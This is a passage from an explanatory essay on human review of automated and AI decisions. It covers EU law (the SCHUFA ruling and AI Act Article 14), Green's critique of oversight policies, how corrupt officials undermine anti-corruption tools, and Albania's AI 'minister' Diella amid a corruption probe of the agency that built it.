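The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on the score, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing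 practices* (2023).

After this ruling, a bank can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. But "draws strongly" sets no percentage, so it is unclear whether the article applies when a bank follows low scores in, say, 70% of cases. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. It does not directly settle whether the article covers a lender that runs its own agent, although an employee who approves almost every freeze gives the agent much the same influence as the score had.

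### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
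- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act's mention of automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. However, the clause requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, so a provider might meet it with a general warning. Such a warning did little to change people's behaviour in the flight simulator. The broader duty to make "effective" oversight possible is more demanding, because a regulator could read it as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. The Act's article on oversight does not say how many they must catch.

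Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where someone can lose their liberty over a false match.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

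Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Union also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

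### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who also co-wrote the experiments on risk scores described earlier, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments adopt algorithms to make decisions more accurate and consistent, but algorithms make mistakes, can be biased and cannot adapt to unusual cases.
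2. Policymakers respond by allowing the algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
3. People cannot reliably provide this oversight.
4. The harms therefore remain, but the public and officials feel safer about the algorithm, and the blame for its failures moves to the reviewer.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the thing that makes a flawed algorithm acceptable.

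Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world to establish what policymakers expect of reviewers. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed the reviewer's discretion (their freedom to choose among permitted outcomes), and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

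Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. Agencies can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Reviewers with real discretion often make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, as some of the judges described earlier did. Under the documents that call for meaningful review, reviewers should understand the algorithm, weigh all the evidence and be free to disagree. But many reviewers already have that freedom and use it badly, explanations often fail to help, and over-reliance persists even after training.

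Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the defendant depends on the judge to notice when it is wrong.

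The third step is too strong if it means that reviewers add nothing. Green himself cites the child-welfare staff who were less likely to follow faulty scores. Most of the evidence measures accuracy, so it shows little about whether reviewers can justify a decision or answer for it. Green supports the claim about false reassurance with examples, but he did not measure how many agencies would have rejected their algorithms without the promise of a human reviewer. An imperfectly reviewed algorithm may also be better than what it replaces, because people in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed usually did better with AI than alone.

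A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections, which is that an agency should have evidence that its reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes if it tells the public they will. Green found no policy that required agencies to test this before using an algorithm.

### Justification first, then public approval

Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm and then win public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

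The agency has to justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses should be banned outright, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how accurate and fair the algorithm has proved in tests. The agency can rely mostly on a well-tested algorithm when a decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

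If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also test them together. It would start in a laboratory with lay people, who are cheaper and quicker to recruit, and then test the staff who will use the system. After adopting the algorithm, it would keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities.

The agency then publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether it may proceed. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how it responded to them.

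This would give the decision to adopt a tool to people with the power to refuse it. But the process would be slow, and a council may lack the expertise to judge a technical report or may approve a tool that mainly harms an unpopular minority. The proposal also holds algorithms to a standard that few agencies apply to their existing staff. If unaided officials make many mistakes, people will continue to be harmed by them during each year of testing and approval. The proposal covers only public bodies, so the lender could adopt its agent without anyone else's approval.

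### The moral crumple zone

The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person similarly protects the system's reputation and the people who designed or bought it.

Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that shows how blame can shift from a system to the people who use it. In the first known US case of its kind, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

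The officers could have looked for other evidence or declined to arrest anyone based on the match, so some of the blame was fair. But the department's leaders had chosen the system, despite public opposition and its known weakness on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

The police chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means 24 wrong matches for every right one. Even a detective who rejected 95% of the wrong matches and kept all the right ones would still accept 1.2 wrong matches for every right one, so disciplining careless detectives can't fix the system. The detective should answer for the checks she skipped, and the chief and the companies should answer for giving her a tool that was nearly always wrong.

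The same distinction applies to the lender. If an employee approves a freeze despite a clear note about the bank's payment failure, she is partly to blame. But she can't see in any single file that the agent is harsher on women. If the lender dismisses her for that bias, it is using her as a crumple zone, to take the blame for a flaw in the system.

### The case for a human decision-maker

Catching errors is only one of the reviewer's three jobs, so a human reviewer may be worth having even if they don't make decisions more accurate. A person can be questioned or fired, and can hear appeals and show mercy.

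A borrower or a court can ask the employee why she approved a freeze and why she spared someone else in a similar position. A language model can answer such questions too, but its answer may have little to do with what produced its recommendation. People also misremember their reasons, but the risk of punishment for lying in court gives a witness a reason to be truthful. Questioning the employee can be useful even if she is no more accurate than the agent, provided she considered the case. If she approved the freeze in six seconds, she can honestly say only that the agent recommended it.

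An appeal lets the borrower present facts that neither the agent nor the employee had. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the AI and neglects whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

Appeals also make the reviewer's task easier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 freezes are wrongful, and that half of the wrongly frozen borrowers appeal, compared with 5% of the others. The reviewer then hears 95 appeals, 50 of them from wrongly frozen borrowers. To improve on the agent's decisions, an employee checking all 1,000 freezes must be more than nine times as likely to cancel a wrongful freeze as a justified one. If she reviews only the appeals, even cancelling freezes at random would do slightly more good than harm, and the borrowers' evidence should help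 her do much better. But the other 50 wrongly frozen borrowers never appeal. Green warns that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the harm may be done before they get one.

Mercy does not depend on accuracy. A borrower may have missed three payments while caring for a dying child. The agent may be right that the loan is risky, and the employee may agree but still leave the account open. Under the formula in the opening section, this counts as overruling right advice. The lender could write a rule for bereavement, but it can't foresee every misfortune that deserves an exception. If reviewers are free to show mercy, though, they will show it unevenly, and a corrupt official can use the same freedom to protect a friend.

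The threat of losing office gives people a reason to take care. Voters can remove a minister and an employer can dismiss a manager, but the threat of being switched off does not make a loan program more careful. This argument holds even if the reviewer does not make decisions more accurate, but it applies only to people who had real control. If the lender dismisses an employee who had a minute and a half for each file, her replacement will face the same 300 proposals, whereas dismissing the manager who set that workload might lead to a change.

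These arguments do not all require a person to approve every decision in advance. A manager can be dismissed for a bad system even if nobody approved its individual decisions, and an appeal officer can listen to a borrower and show mercy after the account is frozen. The case for approval in advance is strongest when the harm is hard to undo, as with an arrest or an operation, because an appeal would come too late.

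### How an authority could check that review is real

Review is more than a formality if the reviewer has enough time, the relevant information, the competence to use it and the freedom to override the AI without being penalised. A regulator or an internal auditor could check each of these without relying on the organisation's description of its process.

To check whether reviewers have enough time, the auditor can time several experienced people as they carefully read a sample of files. If a careful reading takes six minutes, one employee can review 80 proposals in an eight-hour day, and the lender needs four employees for its 300. The auditor can also use the system's logs to count the approvals made within a few seconds of opening the file.

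To check that the reviewer had the information she needed, the auditor can look at decisions that later proved wrong and see whether the fact that would have changed each one was on her screen. If it was in a system she could not open, she had no real chance to catch the mistake. The SCHUFA case is an example of missing information, because a bank employee can't properly assess a score when the agency keeps the score's factors and weights secret.

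Training certificates are weak evidence of competence. Planted errors, described in the section on screens, are a better test because, unlike the approval rate, they distinguish the perfect reviewer from the one who rejects three proposals at random.

Freedom to override is the hardest to check, because an organisation can formally permit overrides while discouraging them in practice. The auditor should check whether rejecting a proposal takes longer than approving it, counts against a productivity target or needs a supervisor's permission. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes it easier to agree with the proposal.

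The auditor should then compare how the lender treated employees who wrongly rejected a proposal with how it treated those who wrongly approved one. If the lender reprimands employees for rejecting a correct freeze but excuses them for approving a wrongful one on the grounds that the agent recommended it, employees are safest approving everything. The auditor can use confidential interviews to find out whether staff believe this is so, even when the disciplinary records are empty.

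## How officials can defeat an anti-corruption tool

The corrupt official in the opening section used final authority to suppress warnings about a friend's contracts. This risk is greatest when an AI's purpose is to catch corrupt officials, because the people who review its warnings may be the ones it should catch, or may work for them. As an argument, the problem runs like this:

1. Governments adopt anti-corruption tools because they cannot trust some officials to use their discretion honestly.
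2. A government that gives officials final authority over a tool's warnings gives them back that discretion.
3. The tool therefore protects the public only as far as those officials are honest, or as far as someone else is watching them.

Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* that a tool may become useless if the people who decide "tinker" with its decisions to protect the guilty. They add that honest reviewers may be scarce, because prosecutors and compliance officers, whose job is to fight corruption, are often highly corrupt themselves. Researchers call this problem the corruption trap.

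### Whether the premises hold

The first premise omits another reason for adopting such tools, the volume of work. In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, an employee of an anti-corruption agency said there were too many tenders for people to look at every project. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, the agency detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after an AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Final authority does little harm when the agency wants to catch people. But the story comes from a state television documentary, which would be unlikely to show a warning the agency had suppressed.

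Ignorance alone can also make officials' decisions look corrupt. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied how tax officials in Dakar, Senegal, valued property. The officials used their own judgement in 47 neighbourhoods, and an algorithm set the values in another 47. The officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. Under their valuations, the effective tax rate would be 1.7% on the most valuable fifth of properties and 3.8% on the least valuable fifth.

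Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the officials undervalued expensive properties because they lacked knowledge. Bribery by rich owners could produce the same pattern, but the officials also undervalued expensive properties in an exercise with photographs, where they had nothing to gain, and meeting the owner made little difference in the field. A government that assumed bribery would have spent money on monitoring the officials, which would not have addressed their lack of knowledge.

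The second premise is too strong if it means that final authority gives officials back all their old discretion. Without a tool to screen tenders, an official can ignore a suspicious bid and leave no trace. With the tool, there is a dated warning and a record of who dismissed it. The official can still ignore the bid, but it is harder to do so unnoticed. This is only true if the system records every dismissal and the official can't delete the record.

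### An example with 1,000 tenders

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 public tenders, of which 50 are rigged. It flags 100, of which 40 are rigged. An honest reviewer dismisses the 60 false warnings and confirms 90% of the true ones, catching 36 rigged tenders. A corrupt reviewer clears 30 rigged tenders won by favoured firms and treats the other 70 warnings as the honest reviewer would, catching nine rigged tenders.

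| Per 1,000 tenders | Tool alone | Honest reviewer | Corrupt reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings dismissed | 0 | 64 | 91 |
| Rigged tenders caught, of 50 | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| Honest tenders treated as rigged | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Right outcomes | 930 | 986 | 959 |

Even the corrupt reviewer seems to improve on the tool in overall accuracy, getting 95.9% of outcomes right compared with the tool's 93%. Most tenders are honest, so anyone who dismisses many warnings will usually be right, and a reviewer who dismissed all 100 would score 95%.

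The tool works equally well in both cases. It flags 40 of the 50 rigged tenders, and 40% of its warnings are correct. But an agency rarely knows which tenders are rigged, so it may judge the tool by the share of warnings its reviewers confirm. The honest reviewer confirms 36% and the corrupt one 9%. The corrupt reviewer can then complain that almost all the tool's warnings are false alarms and propose switching it off.

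The rise in dismissals from 64 to 91 is a clue, but it proves little by itself. An honest reviewer would also dismiss 91 warnings if only ten of the tool's 100 warnings were true. A corrupt reviewer could also bring dismissals back down to 64 by confirming 27 false warnings about firms with no powerful friends. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* describes something similar among customs inspectors, who can improve their fraud figures by targeting traders with no political connections.

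### Where officials can interfere

Officials can tamper with the tool's data long before a warning reaches a reviewer. An official who wants to hide a rigged tender could leave out the losing bids or misspell an owner's name so that it matches no other record. The tool then flags nothing, so nobody has to override it.

Evidence that officials manipulate a tool's inputs comes from Colombia, where a poverty score decided who could receive social benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials received the formula for the score, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cut-off for benefits. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. People had left the formula intact but changed the data entered into it so that some households would qualify.

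Whoever sets the criteria and thresholds decides which wrongdoing the tool can report. If an agency set the tender tool to flag only the 20 most suspicious tenders, or to skip emergency contracts, it could protect favoured firms without dismissing any warnings. Such a change is hard to challenge because an honest agency could also want fewer warnings, given that investigators are busy and 60 of every 100 warnings are false.

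An agency can fail to act on a warning even after a reviewer confirms it. *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes satellite systems that detect illegal logging. It reports that Brazil's federal agencies responded to fewer than 1% of deforestation incidents during the 2019–2022 presidential term. This may be partly because they had too few staff for such a large forest. But the government decides how many staff the agencies have, so it can prevent a response without telling anyone to ignore a warning.

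Finally, officials who control the agency that runs the tool can cut its budget, replace its staff or turn it off.

### Zero Trust

China's Zero Trust programme seems to have met resistance at several of these points. *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (Chen, 2019, *South China Morning Post*) describes the system, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies built. It could compare records from more than 150 government databases to look for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, or a relative bidding for a government contract. If it calculated a high enough chance of corruption, it alerted the authorities.

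The system had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said no officials had been willing to hand over the necessary data, although they usually gave in to pressure. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, in fairly poor and remote areas, because its organisers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance. At least three local governments in Hunan province had switched the system off. An official in another part of Hunan, where it was still running, described its results as a reference and said, "The final decision is always made by humans."

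This fits the argument, but doesn't prove that officials sabotaged the system. The punishments may have been light because the offences were small, and people in the programme said its aim was to stop officials early rather than punish them. Local governments also had legitimate reasons for switching the system off, because no law authorised a machine to search sensitive databases and it could not explain its conclusions well. The authorities did not answer the newspaper's questions, so the account of their motives rests mostly on unnamed researchers who had worked on the system and may have preferred to blame its users. Figures on how many warnings each local authority received and what it did with them would be better evidence, but Chen's report gives only the number of people caught.

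China has since kept the same division of labour. Its early 2026 guidelines on AI in public tendering, also described by The Standard, call for systems that find clues to bid-rigging and "provide a reference" for the authorities.

### Tampering with a random draw

Many courts use a simpler safeguard than AI, in which a computer picks a judge at random for each case so that nobody can choose a friendly one. The computer makes no recommendation for an official to override, but people have still found ways around the draw.

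HotNews.ro, a Romanian news site, lists several ways to manipulate the random assignment of court cases: changing the system's settings, keeping files locked for a while, moving a case to another judge afterwards or repeatedly replacing members of the panel. It also describes a study in which half of Romanian magistrates believed that assignment was not random, though their belief is weak evidence of tampering. In Ukraine, Slidstvo.Info's *Kharkiv Judge on Order* reports six cases in which someone manipulated the automatic distribution in favour of one judge. In Bulgaria, the investigative site Bivol found that a court had allocated the same juror to 24 of 27 cases, and says that an inquiry by the country's judicial council confirmed its findings. According to BILI's *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*, a legal institute inspected three Bulgarian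 courts and concluded that someone could interfere with the software without authorisation.

These reports show that the draws were open to abuse, but contain less evidence of how common the abuse was or what it cost. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, measured both at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Customs rules there required a computer to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, taking workload into account. The researchers counted how often each inspector handled declarations from each customs broker, an agent who files importers' paperwork, and compared this with what chance would produce.

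Inspector assignments broke the rules for 10% of declarations. These declarations had a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Without the scheme, the port would have collected about 3% more tax. Chalendard and colleagues observed no bribes but argue that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted.

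Ordinary performance figures would not have exposed the corrupt inspectors, because the most corrupt ones collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. Suppose an honest inspector receives declarations with an average of $100 in tax due and collects all of it. A corrupt inspector arranges to receive declarations with an average of $200 due and lets the brokers underpay by $50 on each. The corrupt inspector collects $150 per declaration and therefore appears to perform better than the honest one.

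### What officials know and the tool does not

A government could respond by taking final authority away from officials altogether. It would then lose whatever honest officials know and the tool does not. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, tested this with tax audits in Senegal. Inspectors chose half of the firms to audit in a year, and an algorithm that scored firms for risk chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and did not reduce corruption. (Another 2025 version of the paper gives 89% instead of 47%, but the reproducibility package from January 2026 has the lower figure.)

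The 17-point gap could have arisen because officials failed to act on the tool's output. The tax authority kept control over the order of the full audits, according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. The researchers could only encourage managers to alternate between the algorithm's choices and the others, so an office could have left the algorithm's until last. Inspectors might have avoided those firms to protect them, or because the cases looked unpromising. Bachas and colleagues think their results fit the second kind of explanation, in which inspectors had expertise, the task was complex and the data were poor. They calculate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

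In the Dakar property study, by contrast, the algorithm outperformed the officials. A version that used details officials had recorded reduced the gap between assessed and market values by 45%. A version that used only remotely collected data did better, reducing it by 56%, because officials had entered wrong details.

The algorithms probably performed so differently because they had different data to learn from. Professional valuers had supplied 4,916 property values to calibrate the Dakar algorithm, and a building's size is visible from the air. Firms hide tax evasion, and the audit algorithm's designers had no record of true evasion to calibrate it on. A tool for finding rigged tenders has much the same problem as the audit algorithm, because its designers know only about the rigging that somebody has already caught.

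Officials' knowledge can matter in routine administration too. In an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that the share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when an algorithm assigned them instead of a manager. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended this matching. Knebelmann and colleagues raise the same concern, that a fixed system may not capture what officials can discern, citing a 2018 study by Duflo and others of inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

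Taking final authority away from reviewers also moves power to whoever builds and runs the system. A corrupt reviewer can clear only the tenders they review, but a corrupt programmer could exempt a firm from every check. In Toamasina, inspectors had no official say in which declarations they received, so the people who controlled the computer became the ones worth bribing. Albania's Diella, an AI system presented as a government minister, raises the same concern.

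U4 argues that no anti-corruption technology will succeed if the people who deploy it benefit from corruption. It also calls eliminating discretion "ill-conceived" and wants a person to make the final decision, partly because automated systems have wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people, as in Michigan. These claims are compatible if the person who decides does not benefit from corruption.

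### Tools run by governments and tools run by citizens

Köbis and colleagues contrast government-run tools with tools run by citizens or journalists. A government can use unpublished records, as Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General did to calculate corruption scores for individuals. A government tool also usually sends its warnings to an investigator privately, so a false warning need not ruin anybody's reputation. Köbis and colleagues therefore think that its designers can err toward flagging too many people rather than too few. But this privacy also lets a dishonest investigator suppress a true warning.

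Rosie, a Brazilian program run outside the government, searches government officials' published expense claims for suspicious ones, posts them on Twitter and asks its followers to investigate. No official can dismiss a warning before the public sees it, and journalists and campaigners have less reason than officials to hide one. But a mistaken warning publicly accuses an innocent person. Köbis and colleagues suggest that such tools should avoid false accusations even if this means missing more corruption.

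In the tender example, suppose a group of journalists ran a stricter version of the tool that flagged 25 tenders, 20 of them rigged. They would publish five false accusations instead of 60, and expose fewer rigged tenders than the 36 that an honest government reviewer catches but more than the nine that a corrupt one does. On these figures, the government's tool would catch more on average unless more than about 59% of its reviewers were corrupt. Exposure is also worth less than a confirmed finding, because journalists can't cancel a contract.

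A government can also undermine citizens' tools by no longer publishing the data they need. The tools depend on volunteers too. Köbis and colleagues write that the website of a Nigerian system for truckers to report bribe demands at checkpoints had disappeared, and that reports to an Indian bribery website had plummeted. People may also become cynical and stop paying attention if a tool sends them a constant stream of accusations.

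### The trouble with easy overrides

Easy overrides help reviewers correct an AI's mistakes, as the section on screens explained, but in an anti-corruption tool, dishonest reviewers can also use them to hide true warnings.

Making overrides slow is a poor solution because it would deter the honest reviewer, who gains nothing from a dismissal, more than the corrupt one, who gains a great deal. If each dismissal required half an hour of paperwork, the honest reviewer would spend 32 hours on 64 dismissals and would be tempted to confirm some doubtful warnings instead, which would send honest firms to the investigators. The corrupt reviewer would need 15 hours to clear the tenders of 30 favoured firms, which is little work if the contracts are worth millions.

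A better design would keep dismissals easy to make but hard to hide, and would let someone else reverse them. Letting another person read the reasons later would do little harm to an honest reviewer, but it would remove the secrecy that a corrupt reviewer's scheme depends on.

Scrutiny burdens honest reviewers too. If auditors check only dismissed warnings, reviewers are safest confirming everything, so auditors should check confirmed warnings as well. That would also reveal a reviewer who keeps up their confirmation rate by confirming false warnings about unconnected firms. Köbis and colleagues add that officials who feel constantly watched may work less or leave, and that this harm could outweigh the benefit of catching a few more corrupt people.

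### Reasons, second reviewers, publicity and audit

Better information will not help much if the reviewers are corrupt. The World Bank's summary describes another experiment in Madagascar, in which inspectors received detailed comments on the risks of some high-risk declarations. They reported more fraud, but tax collection hardly changed, and it changed least for the declarations that should have yielded the most tax.

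A log of reviewers' reasons doesn't stop a corrupt official by itself, but it makes the other checks possible. The reasons are useful if someone can check them. An auditor can test "The two bidders have different owners in the company register" in minutes, while "No sign of collusion" could be written about any tender. The agency should store the log where neither the reviewer nor the reviewer's superiors can edit it.

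A second reviewer protects the public only if both reviewers must agree to dismiss a warning. If either could dismiss one alone, the firm would just have another person it could bribe. In the tender example, the second reviewer would look again at the 91 warnings that the corrupt reviewer dismissed, 31 of which are true. If this person recognised 90% of the true ones, the number of rigged tenders caught would rise from nine to about 37.

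The two reviewers also need to be independent. If one official in five would take a bribe, and the agency drew two at random from separate bodies, both would be corrupt in one case in 25. The calculation fails if the firm can influence the choice of the second reviewer, or if the reviewers belong to the same social circle. In Toamasina, customs officials and brokers often socialised, and many brokers had once been customs officials or had hired some.

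Publishing the warnings would let outsiders see which ones an agency had dismissed. But publishing all 100 at once would cast suspicion on 60 honest tenders. The agency could instead publish the facts behind each warning, such as that only one firm bid, without giving a verdict. Or it could publish each dismissal, with its reason, after the reviewer had decided. In Colombia, manipulation of the poverty score was smaller in places with more community organisations, according to a working-paper version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. This suggests that local scrutiny helps, although such places may differ in other ways.

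Publishing the exact formula is riskier. Köbis and colleagues warn that a transparent algorithm may be easier for corrupt people to game, and the break in Colombia's scores appeared just when local officials received the formula. An agency could keep the exact thresholds from bidders and the officials who enter data, but it should show them to an auditor, who could check whether someone had changed a threshold to spare a firm.

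An outside audit can be cheap if the auditor chooses the cases at random. Suppose the auditor reopens ten dismissed warnings. The honest reviewer dismisses warnings about 64 tenders, four of which are rigged, so the auditor would find an average of 0.6 rigged tenders. The corrupt reviewer dismisses warnings about 91, of which 31 are rigged, so the average would be 3.4. The auditor must be able to recognise a rigged tender and must not let the agency pick the files.

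The auditor should also check whether anyone investigated the confirmed warnings and whether every tender reached the tool. A case from Madagascar shows why the second check matters. After Chalendard and colleagues reported their findings, the customs service suspended the head of its IT department and let an outside organisation assign declarations at random. At first this almost eliminated the suspicious pairings. Within a few months, however, IT staff had found a way to withhold some declarations from the outside organisation, and the pairings returned among those. The researchers compared all the declarations that brokers had registered with the ones the organisation had received, and found that IT staff had withheld 7.2% of the registered declarations.

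For tenders, an auditor could make the same comparison with the treasury's record of payments to contractors, since a firm that wins a rigged contract still has to be paid. The agency that runs the tool should not control that record.

All these checks need protection from the people they threaten. According to the World Bank, Madagascar's reforms depended on customs managers who persisted through strikes and personal threats, with support from the finance ministry. An auditor will have no such support if the ministers who could provide it are taking a share of the contracts. Publication outside the government may then be the only check those ministers can't stop.

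## Albania's Diella and the officials who sign off its work

Albania's government plans to use an AI system called Diella to keep corruption out of public tenders, and says that officials will make the final decisions. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built the system over allegations that its own tenders were rigged.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella went online on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella had logged 972,000 interactions by September 2025, according to a government profile quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

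That month, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. He said it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", as Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reports. According to The Express Tribune (2025), the government gave no details of human oversight or safeguards against manipulation.

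Opposition members banged on their desks when Rama presented the cabinet to parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government played a recorded video in which the avatar said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September.

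Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget. Presidential decrees made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning", as translated in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

### The planned process

Rama described the plan in a speech in November 2026, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. AI would help analyse risks and draft the tender documents. Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates themselves. According to the agency's summary of the speech, people will still make the decisions.

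The government has not clearly explained which official would approve what. The analysis below assumes that a human expert must sign off each stage and can change the system's output. It uses an invented tender for 1,000 school laptops and does not allege that any Albanian official has done what it describes.

| Stage | What an honest expert could correct | What a dishonest expert could change |
|---|---|---|
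| Contract terms and specifications | Remove a feature that only one maker's laptops have | Add a feature that only a friend's firm can supply |
| Eligibility criteria | Lower a turnover requirement that needlessly excludes small firms | Require a certificate that only the friend's firm holds |
| Price limit | Lower a limit based on inflated past prices | Raise the limit so that the friend can charge more |
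| Document checks | Accept a firm whose tax payment has not yet reached the register | Accept the friend's false document, or exclude a rival over a trivial gap |
| Bid evaluation | Ask a firm to explain a very low price before rejecting it | Reject a rival's low price as unrealistic |

A dishonest change at an early stage can make the later stages look honest. If the specification requires a laptop that only one firm stocks, that firm may be the only bidder. The system can then evaluate the bid correctly, and the expert can approve the evaluation in good faith. A log that covered only the evaluation would not show the fraud.

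An expert can also let a bad result through without changing anything. Suppose laptops cost €500 each, but six of the last ten contracts were rigged at €650. A system that averaged past prices would set the limit at €590, which is 18% too high. An honest expert who checked current prices would lower it, but a dishonest one could approve it, and the log would show that a person had approved the system's limit.

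More signatures do not necessarily mean more protection, because each expert controls a different stage. If one expert in ten is dishonest and five work on each tender, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A firm that needs to corrupt only one stage can approach any of the five. The extra signatures would help only if the experts checked each other's changes.

### The investigation of AKSHI

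In December 2025, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, carried out an operation against eight people. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. A court had ordered the detention of two businessmen whom prosecutors accuse of leading the scheme, but they evaded the police. The other four, three businessmen and a deputy director of the Tirana police, could not leave the country, and the authorities suspended the police official.

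Prosecutors have examined 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. According to the December report, the three businessmen are suspected of helping through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders.

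The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists, published its findings on the case in August 2026, and 24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarises them. Prosecutors claim the bribes included wine boxes filled with cash. A technology entrepreneur said that men using a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They let him go after he agreed. Prosecutors suspect the same group organised the kidnapping.

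Prosecutors have not proved any of these allegations in court. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), an EFE news agency report in El País, says there is no sign that anyone has used the platform to commit irregularities.

In mid-August 2026 the accused faced charges but no indictment, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports. The investigation was still open in November. Their positions have changed since the first arrests:

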